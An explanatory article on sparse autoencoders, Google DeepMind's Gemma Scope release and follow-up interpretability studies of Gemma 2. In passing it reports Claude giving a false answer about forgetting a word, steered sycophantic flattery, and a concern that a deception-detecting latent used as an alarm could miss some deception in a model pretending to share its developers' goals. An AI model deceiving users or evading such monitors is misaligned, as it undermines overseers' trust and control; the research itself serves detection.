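# Gemma Scope and the Rise and Deprioritization of Sparse Autoencoders

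## What sparse autoencoders do and who could train them before mid-2024

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few pieces, in the hope that people will find the pieces easier to understand than the whole. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained networks to explain their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) described the family of methods that includes SAEs as the field's most popular way to break a network into parts without labels.

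Two months later, the DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope reported that SAEs had performed worse than a simpler method on a safety task, and that it was shifting its effort to other work. But in December 2025 it released a larger collection, Gemma Scope 2. Many outside researchers rely on such releases because they cannot afford to build the tools themselves, so the episode also raises the question of how much a company that gives away research tools steers the work of the people who use them.

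### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. One such list, the residual stream, runs through all the layers, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. Each layer also contains neurons, units that each produce one number. The obvious way to find out what a model is doing would be to examine each neuron in turn and note which texts make it respond.

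This mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions (numbers in the activation) by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. A space can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular, which may be good enough for a network. The drawback is interference, which means that when one concept is present, every direction not quite perpendicular to it also shows a little activity.

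Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial concepts into a shorter list and then recover the original. In one case the network had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When all the concepts were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent most of the time, it began to store the extra ones too, at angles to the rest. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a final step that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) removes much of the remaining interference. Networks without that step never stored the extra concepts. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference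 Weights*, still called interference a central issue for understanding a model as a whole, rather than just its behavior on one example.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain why with a small calculation. Take a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes two meanings. The remaining option was to leave the model unchanged and separate the meanings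 in its activations afterwards.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f that is almost all zeros, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use, with the letters simplified:

f = JumpReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

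Each latent consists of a learned direction, which is a column of D, and its strength on the current token, which is an entry of f. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is far larger than the number of dimensions in x. To get a latent's raw score, the encoder multiplies the activation by that latent's row of E and adds a constant from b. JumpReLU keeps the score if it exceeds that latent's own threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset c.

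Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. L0 is the number of active latents, and λ, which the researcher chooses, sets the penalty for each one. Training uses no labels, so nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Researchers hope that if a model builds each activation from a few concept directions, the SAE with the lowest loss will use those same directions. This presupposes that concepts are directions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, there is good support for the view that some are, but the stronger claim that all of them are is false for some models. Lieberum and colleagues use the term "latents" partly to distinguish what the SAE learned from the concepts researchers hope it represents.

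Training the thresholds requires a special method, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*. Networks learn by making small changes that lower the loss, but for any one activation a small change in a threshold usually has no effect, because the latent stays on or off as before. Over many activations, the same change switches a few latents on or off. Switching a latent off removes a penalty of λ from the loss but adds some error. The method estimates which effect is larger, using only scores in a narrow window around the threshold, and moves the threshold accordingly.

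### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two dimensions and equals (3, 1), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, and there are no bias terms. The raw scores are 3, 1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The third score is high even though the first two directions already account for the whole activation. This interference occurs because the third direction is not perpendicular to either of the others.

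With thresholds of 2, 1.5 and 2.8, only the first latent fires, so L0 is 1. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), which misses the second number by 1, so the squared error is 1. If the second threshold drops below 1, the second latent fires too and the reconstruction is exact, but L0 rises to 2. The table shows two more cases.

| Setting | Reconstruction | Squared error | L0 | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
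|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 2, 1.5, 2.8 | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Second threshold below 1 | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| No thresholds (plain ReLU) | (4.56, 3.08) | 6.76 | 3 | 7.06 | 12.76 |
| One latent pointing straight at (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |

An SAE accepts some reconstruction error in order to use fewer latents, and λ sets how much. The exact two-latent answer has a lower loss than the one-latent answer at λ = 0.1, the same loss at λ = 1, and a higher loss at λ = 2. The third row shows that without the thresholds, interference counts as a real signal and spoils the reconstruction.

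The last row is troubling because a latent that points straight at this particular activation has the lowest loss in the table at either sparsity penalty, yet it is only a copy of the data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case. An infinitely wide SAE with one latent for every possible activation would have no error and an L0 of 1, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". So error and L0 don't measure whether the latents are useful. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure that did, found nothing satisfactory, and relied partly on reading through latents by hand. When Gemma Scope came out, Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE.

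### Probes, steering and transcoders

One older alternative to SAEs that needs less compute is the linear probe, a simple classifier for one chosen property. To train one, a researcher labels texts by whether they have the property, records the model's activations on them, and fits a direction and a cut-off that separate the two groups. A probe can detect only properties the researcher thought to look for, and the direction it finds may correlate with the property without affecting the model's behavior.

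Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. The direction can come from a probe, from subtracting the activations of one set of texts from those of another, or from an SAE latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held a latent for sycophantic praise at five times its usual maximum in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then told the model that they had just invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model had pointed out that the saying was old, but with steering it called the user an unmatched genius.

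A transcoder has an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, like an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs the activation it is given.

Templeton and colleagues give two reasons to train an SAE even though a probe takes little compute. First, once an SAE is trained, its millions of latents are available to everyone, and finding a relevant one takes a prompt or two, while each new probe may need its own data set. Second, an SAE can reveal things nobody was looking for. When they asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, its default response was that it had. They noticed that a latent for internal conflict and dilemmas was active just before this false answer. When they set that latent to twice its maximum, the response instead included the word and an explanation that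 Claude could not forget it.

Templeton and colleagues also compared their latents directly with probes built from the same handful of examples they had used to find the latents. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. But a handful of examples is very little data for building a probe, and they confined the result to such cases, leaving open whether latents had an advantage in practice. Later tests used proper labeled data, and in DeepMind's tests, in March 2025, probes did better than latents.

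### From toy models to GPT-4

The idea of using SAEs on language models came soon after the toy models of September 2022. By the end of that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted an interim report on using SAEs to take concepts out of superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that report in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They came from EleutherAI, Apollo Research, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and the research training program MATS, none of which is a large AI company, and they studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

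Their test of readability has become standard. A language model is given texts on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in other texts, and the latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing. In the early layers, SAE latents scored much higher than neurons, random directions and directions found by older statistical methods. The lead shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. Scores also varied widely between individual latents. Of the first five in one layer, a latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that was supposed to track the actions of a subject or object scored below zero.

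In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published results from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They focused on an SAE that split the activity of those neurons into 4,096 latents. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The neuron whose activity matched the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic feature. When they trained a second model from a different random start, its SAE produced a closely matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91. This is fairly good evidence that the latent is not just an accident of one training run. However, they chose to showcase latents that were easy to check, and the Arabic one had gaps. For example,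 it did not fire on the prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead.

Both of these early projects used a plain ReLU instead of thresholds. The loss above penalizes the number of active latents, but these projects penalized their total strength (the L1 penalty), because a count gives training no useful gradient. This penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE systematically underestimates the strength of active latents. In the worked example, if only the first latent is active and each unit of strength adds 2 to the loss, the loss is lowest at a strength of 2, although the true value is 3.

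Much of the work in 2024 went into fixing this. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced an encoder in which one part selects which latents fire and another sets how strongly, with the penalty applied only to the first. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the older design for a similar reconstruction. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the k highest scores for each token, a design called TopK. The JumpReLU SAE followed in July 2024, and in tests on Gemma 2 9B it reconstructed activations at least as well as the Gated and TopK designs at the same sparsity. These designs improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, the two quantities in the loss, but did not clearly make latents easier to interpret. In a blind study,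 raters found Gated latents about as interpretable as those of the older design, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results when they compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents.

Before the Gated SAE paper came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team was also using SAEs to break down steering directions that other people had found, with mixed results.

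The two largest demonstrations came from Google DeepMind's competitors. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and deception, and many responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on a typical token. In the largest SAE, however, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

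Gao and colleagues followed in June with an SAE of 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4, and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. To measure what the SAE left out, they replaced GPT-4's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, where 0% means the replacement does as much damage as wiping out the activation.

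### What outsiders could afford

Most researchers could not repeat work of this kind. A probe needs only some labeled examples and a few minutes of computing, while an SAE needs billions of activations, which have to be produced by running the language model. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for their one-layer model, and Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens for GPT-4. The SAE itself is also large. For an activation of 4,000 numbers and a width of 131,072, the encoder and decoder together hold about a billion weights (2 × 4,000 × 131,072), and that covers a single layer. Following a computation through a whole model requires an SAE for every layer, each usually with more parameters than the layer it describes. As late as January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could not say how much computing full coverage would take relative to training the model itself, since they knew of no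 public attempt at it.

As a result, according to Lieberum and colleagues, studies of SAEs tended either to use small models or to examine the residual stream at a single layer of more modern ones. They had their own release to justify, but the published work supports their account. Cunningham and colleagues had used Pythia models of at most 410 million parameters, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, with far more computing power, had each covered only one layer of a commercial model.

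Besides the cost, outside researchers lacked access to the models. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed, and Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size. Anthropic and OpenAI published web pages where anyone could browse latents and the texts that activated them. But outsiders could not run a new sentence through the models and record the activations, or switch off a latent to see what changed, so they could not check whether a latent's label was accurate. OpenAI did release its code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. These were enough for practicing the method and comparing designs, but much less helpful for studying how a model refuses a harmful request or reasons through a problem, because GPT-2 small does neither to any useful degree. Gemma 2 was more capable and its weights were public, but nobody outside a large laboratory was likely to pay for SAEs on all of its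 layers.

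## The first Gemma Scope release and the studies built on it

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. The main set contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many latents probably overlap. The release covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the largest, which has about 27 billion. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues said they hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research.

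### What the release contained and what it cost

Each layer of Gemma 2 has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP sublayer then processes each token on its own. Both add their results to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the output of each sublayer and on the residual stream at the end of the layer. They did this at two widths for all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model, for a total of 408 SAEs. The table shows these and the smaller sets that make up the rest of the release.

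| Model | Where the SAEs sit | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Both sublayers and residual stream, all 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Both sublayers and residual stream, all 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream, 3 layers | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream, 3 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for comparing widths | Residual stream, one middle layer each | 16,384 to 524,288, doubling each time |
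| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, widest | Residual stream, 3 layers each | About 1 million |

For each combination of model, location and width, the team released several versions with different L0 values, so users could choose a balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting all of these versions. It also includes one set of transcoders for the 2B model.

The narrowest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the others on 8 billion. The project used more than 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia. Eight billion activations from a single location in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. The team needed the same activations many times to train SAEs with different settings, and keeping them for 10 to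 100 days cost less than a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them.

Training a single SAE costs much less than training the whole suite. With well-tuned code, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 latents. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. A university group with a decent budget could have trained one for a single layer, provided it could also produce and store the activations. Gemma Scope was expensive because it involved training some 2,000 SAEs. The release therefore helped most with research that needed many layers, or many SAEs trained in the same way, and somewhat less with research that needed one good SAE.

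Gemma Scope's CC-BY-4.0 license lets anyone use, change and republish the SAEs, including commercially, as long as they credit the source. Gemma 2 has a separate license with Google's own terms.

### Why it covered every layer

Lieberum and colleagues wanted the release to support circuit analysis, which tries to explain a model's behavior as a chain of steps, each carried out by identifiable parts of the network. Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in France. An SAE on one middle layer might show that a latent for Paris is active, but not which earlier latents activated it or which later ones use it to produce the answer. To trace the chain, a researcher also needs SAEs on the layers before and after. SAEs on the sublayers help too, because the sublayers compute the updates that are added to the residual stream.

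Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced circuits of latents in smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues thought the same approach might explain behaviors of larger models, such as working through a problem in writing before answering. The list of open problems they published with the SAEs included a section on circuit analysis.

Most researchers would still have struggled with 2,000 files of unlabeled numbers. Much of the practical help came from Neuronpedia, a website that began as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. According to Neuronpedia, players contributed over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but the game addressed only one narrow research question. In early 2024 the site switched to supporting SAE research. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) reported a year of funding from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, with Johnny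 Lin working full-time and Joseph Bloom helping to set the direction.

For Gemma Scope, Lin, Bloom and their colleague Curt Tigges built an interactive demo and a dashboard showing the texts on which each latent fires most strongly. Visitors could search for a latent, test it on their own sentences and use it to steer the model, all in a web browser. Neuronpedia describes its tools as free and usable with "no setup and no GPU". Google's PAIR research group also published an introduction for beginners with a map of 16,384 latents grouped by topic. Many of the latents concerned programming.

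Anyone could start with a tutorial notebook that loads the SAEs and runs them on Gemma 2. DeepMind also released Mishax, the software it had used to access the models' internal activations. Researchers outside the company could use SAELens, a free library for training and running SAEs. It now belongs to Decode, the donation-funded organization behind Neuronpedia.

With these, academics no longer had to collect activations, tune and train the SAEs, measure their basic quality or write a browser for the results. They still had to choose a question, build test data and run Gemma 2 for any large experiment. They also had to check whether a latent did what its dashboard suggested, which turned out to be harder than it looked.

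### The team's own evaluation

To measure how much information an SAE loses, Lieberum and colleagues spliced its reconstructions into the running model, as Gao and colleagues had done with GPT-4, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token across 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They also calculated the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. Splicing is more informative because reconstruction errors differ widely in how much they affect the model's output.

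The two measures sometimes disagreed. SAEs on the residual stream and on the sublayers reproduced a similar share of the variation, but splicing in a residual stream SAE did more damage. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because all information from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream, while each sublayer adds only a little to it. Of the text collections tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, possibly because the training text was mostly English.

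When the team spliced base-model SAEs into the chat version of the 9B model, the model predicted its own replies only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the chat version. This was convenient for later users, because many safety questions concern chat models and nearly all the released SAEs were for base models, which only continue text. At the same L0, splicing in transcoders did more damage than splicing in SAEs for MLP outputs, the reverse of what earlier work had found on GPT-2 small. The team offered several possible reasons, including a coding error.

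Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0, but Lieberum and colleagues warned that the widest SAE is not necessarily the best choice. A concept that has one latent in a narrow SAE may split into several specialized latents in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting. The extra latents may also represent common combinations of concepts instead of concepts the narrow SAE had missed. The team released matching SAEs at different widths so that others could study these effects.

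The paper repeated the team's earlier finding that human raters saw little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs in how understandable their latents were. Automated scoring of written descriptions gave the same result. Both tests compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so they could not show whether SAEs are a good way to understand a model. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that much was unsettled and called SAEs "still an immature technique". The field had no agreed measure of quality, so the first outside users had many SAEs but no reliable way to tell good ones from bad.

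### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to study hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact. When asked about a person it has no information on, a chat model sometimes invents an answer and sometimes replies "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues investigated whether anything inside the model distinguishes names it has facts about from names it doesn't.

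They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 about each one, for example who directed a film or where a player was born. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They ran the SAE for each layer on the last token of each name. A latent's score was the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse for latents that fired more often on unknown names. To find latents that worked across all four types of name, they ranked each latent by its lowest score among the four.

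In the 2B model, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. The best "known" latent fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". In a test on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown latent fired on 53% and the known latent on 6%. The difference is clearly in the expected direction, but the unknown latent missed almost half of the songs, even though nearly all of them should have been new to the model.

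Next, they steered the chat version of the 2B model with these latents while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown direction made it decline to answer almost every time. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that direction, it declined far less often. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player.

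Steering added a vector about twice as large as the residual stream itself, and its effect could be uneven. In one example, the model answered without steering that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its reply no longer made sense.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. Attention heads move information between tokens, and earlier research had found some that retrieve facts about a name from earlier in the text. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to known names. Steering with the unknown latent reduced that attention, and the reduction was significantly larger than with a random latent in nine of ten comparisons. In the 9B model, this was true of the top unknown latent in only one of ten comparisons, but of the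 second-best in nine. Because famous names are easier to predict, they also checked whether the latents simply responded to how predictable the words were, and found a correlation close to zero.

This is fairly good evidence that the latents affect whether the 2B model answers, though the evidence is weaker for larger models. It is less clear that the study needed an SAE, because the researchers already had labels for known and unknown names, which are enough to train a linear probe. Their controls were random latents and random vectors, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would have found an equally good direction. The SAEs did let them search every layer quickly and see what else each latent responded to.

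Ferrando and colleagues repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using Llama Scope, a suite from Fudan University that Neuronpedia also hosts. The main pattern held, except that steering with the known latent did not reduce refusals. The study therefore didn't require Gemma Scope, but Llama Scope came out months later, and the two lead authors had been testing Gemma Scope before its release. Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the small chat model, so for the part of the study on signs of uncertainty just before an answer, the team used one that another researcher had trained for the earlier Gemma 2B.

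Ferrando and Obeso did the work through MATS. Their two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were DeepMind staff who had helped build Gemma Scope.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) had reported a less welcome discovery two months earlier. The group had no DeepMind authors and did the work through LASR Labs, another research training program. They studied the task of naming a word's first letter, because they always knew the right answer. Gemma 2 2B can do this task, so the information must be somewhere in its activations. They trained a linear probe for each letter and then looked for the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's, using all of Gemma Scope's residual stream SAEs for the model with widths of 16,384 and 65,536.

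Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched, but no SAE did as well as the probes. At low L0, the letter latents seldom fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, they fired on more words of both kinds.

In one case, latent 6510 of a layer 3 SAE looks like a detector for words starting with S, and it fires on most of them, but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, and its direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. That part is about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off latent 1085, the model's confidence that "short" starts with S fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off had almost no effect.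 For "short", the specific latent had replaced the general one in representing the first letter, a fault they named feature absorption.

They traced the cause to the training objective. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1: p for a general concept ("starts with S") and c for a specific one ("short"). Whenever c is present, p is too. Let a number δ between 0 and 1 say how far the specific latent has absorbed the general concept:

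general latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

specific latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

If only the general concept is present, the activation is p. The general latent has strength 1, the specific latent has strength 0, and the reconstruction is p. If both are present, the activation is p + c, and the strengths are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is exact for every δ. So the error term in the loss gives training no reason to avoid absorption. The sparsity penalty rewards it. With an L1 penalty, the cost is the total strength of the latents, which is 2 − δ when both concepts are present and 1 when only the general one is.

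Suppose the general concept occurs on 25% of tokens, and the specific one on 5%. Without absorption, the average total strength is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30. With full absorption (δ = 1), the general latent is off whenever the specific one is on, so the average falls to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25. The training penalty for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs depends on the number of active latents instead of their total strength, but the average number also falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

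Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data made from four known directions. When the four directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one could appear only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version, as expected from the algebra. They saw the same result in a variant of the TopK design, because a limit on active latents also rewards using one fewer.

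"A is for Absorption" counted how often the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope SAEs failed to activate on a word that a probe classified correctly, while a single other latent carried the letter information instead. This happened more often in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several other latents carry the information or the main latent activates weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

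The result matters because people interpret a latent using a dashboard of texts on which it fires, which doesn't show the words it misses. Bricken and colleagues could find the gaps in their Arabic latent because Arabic script is easy to check, but nobody has a complete list of deceptive sentences for checking a deception latent. A deception latent used as an alarm could therefore miss some kinds of deception while appearing to work well.

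Absorption is unusually easy to find with first letters, since every word has one and most words have their own latent. It is harder to say how common absorption is for concepts like deception, but the argument applies wherever one concept implies another, which must be very common in language.

Gemma Scope let Chanin and colleagues show how absorption varied with width, sparsity and depth across hundreds of SAEs trained in the same way, on a model that could spell. They had no comparable set of their own. They could have shown that absorption exists without Gemma Scope, since they also found it in SAEs they trained on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using a single GPU for each. Joseph Bloom, a co-author, had helped make the Gemma Scope demo but did not work at DeepMind.

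### SAEBench

The usual measures cannot detect absorption, because the reconstruction stays exact and L0 improves. To address the broader problem of faults that these measures miss, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests. They did not combine the results into a single quality score, arguing that its weights would be arbitrary and that researchers should instead look at the properties they need.

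| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text with the SAE spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it fires |
| k-sparse probing | How well one, two or five latents detect a labeled concept, such as the topic of a news story |
| Feature absorption | How much of the first-letter information sits in the wrong latents |
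| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one category affects that category alone |

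In RAVEL, for instance, a good SAE should let a researcher change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the city's language stays French.

The test for spurious correlations starts with a deliberately bad classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They find the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, set them to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

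score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a properly trained classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, and a properly trained classifier reached 90%, the score would be 0.5. To score high, the SAE must represent gender and profession in separate latents, with most of its information about gender in a small group of latents.

Karvonen and colleagues could not use Gemma Scope as their main test material because almost all its SAEs share one design. They instead trained over 200 of their own, covering seven designs, three widths and a range of L0 values, at one middle layer in each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, a small fraction of what the Gemma Scope SAEs had used. When they tested some of these SAEs earlier in training, many scores were close to their final values after only 50 million tokens. They cautioned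 that small gains in a score could still reflect important improvements, especially for wide SAEs. Even so, the results suggest that someone who needs an SAE for a single layer can get a usable one with fairly little training.

A design called Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight tests at typical values of L0. It requires small groups of its latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general concepts to keep their own latents instead of being absorbed. It was worse at reconstruction than the TopK designs, so ranking the designs by reconstruction at a given L0, as most earlier papers did, would have missed the design that was best at keeping concepts separate.

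Karvonen and colleagues then ran their tests on Gemma Scope's SAEs at several layers, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million. Wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but worse on absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The widest SAEs therefore reconstructed best but separated concepts less cleanly. This supports the warning from Lieberum and colleagues about width and agrees with Chanin and colleagues on absorption. Layer also mattered for unlearning, where the SAEs at the deepest layer tested in each model scored near zero at every width.

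The benchmark has weaknesses. Several tests rely on concepts with labeled data, and these concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Scores for k-sparse probing varied so little that they barely distinguished between designs. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly. The full set of tests needs little compute, though. On an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, it takes a little under two hours per SAE after about two and a half hours of preparation.

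The main comparison of designs therefore needed Gemma 2 but not Gemma Scope. The results at widths up to 1 million did need Gemma Scope, because the widest SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained had about 65,000 latents. Two authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, were members of the Gemma Scope team. Nanda helped design the benchmark and supervised the project with Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and Conmy worked on the unlearning test. Lin, Tigges and Bloom of Neuronpedia were also authors, as was David Chanin, who worked on the absorption test.

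SAEBench, which appeared in March 2025, mostly compares SAEs with one another, but it also reports that simpler baseline methods beat SAEs on several of its eight tests. Karvonen and colleagues kept those tests anyway to cover a wider range of properties.

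## DeepMind's test on harmful prompts and its decision to deprioritize sparse autoencoders

SAEBench appeared in March 2025. On March 26, Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues at Google DeepMind posted a more pessimistic set of research notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Seven of the eight had helped build Gemma Scope. The notes' main experiment tested whether SAE latents could help detect harmful requests to a chat model.

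### Why the team wanted a practical task

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so an SAE's latents can't be checked against one. Smith and colleagues thought the latents showed far more structure than chance would produce. But when they typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, not all the latents that fired matched a clear explanation. They also doubted that a single true set of concepts exists.

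L0 and reconstruction error were poor measures of an SAE's usefulness. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), nobody knew how low reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful for a given purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda (2025) said that the team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs and had learned little in the first half of that year.

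So the team began to ask what SAEs could be used for. Even an imperfect picture of a model might be enough to find out, for instance, whether it is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with problems that hard, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them. The test should therefore be a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. Sorting harmful requests from harmless ones qualifies because it has right answers and any method can be tested on it, whereas only methods that produce latents can be tested on finding understandable latents.

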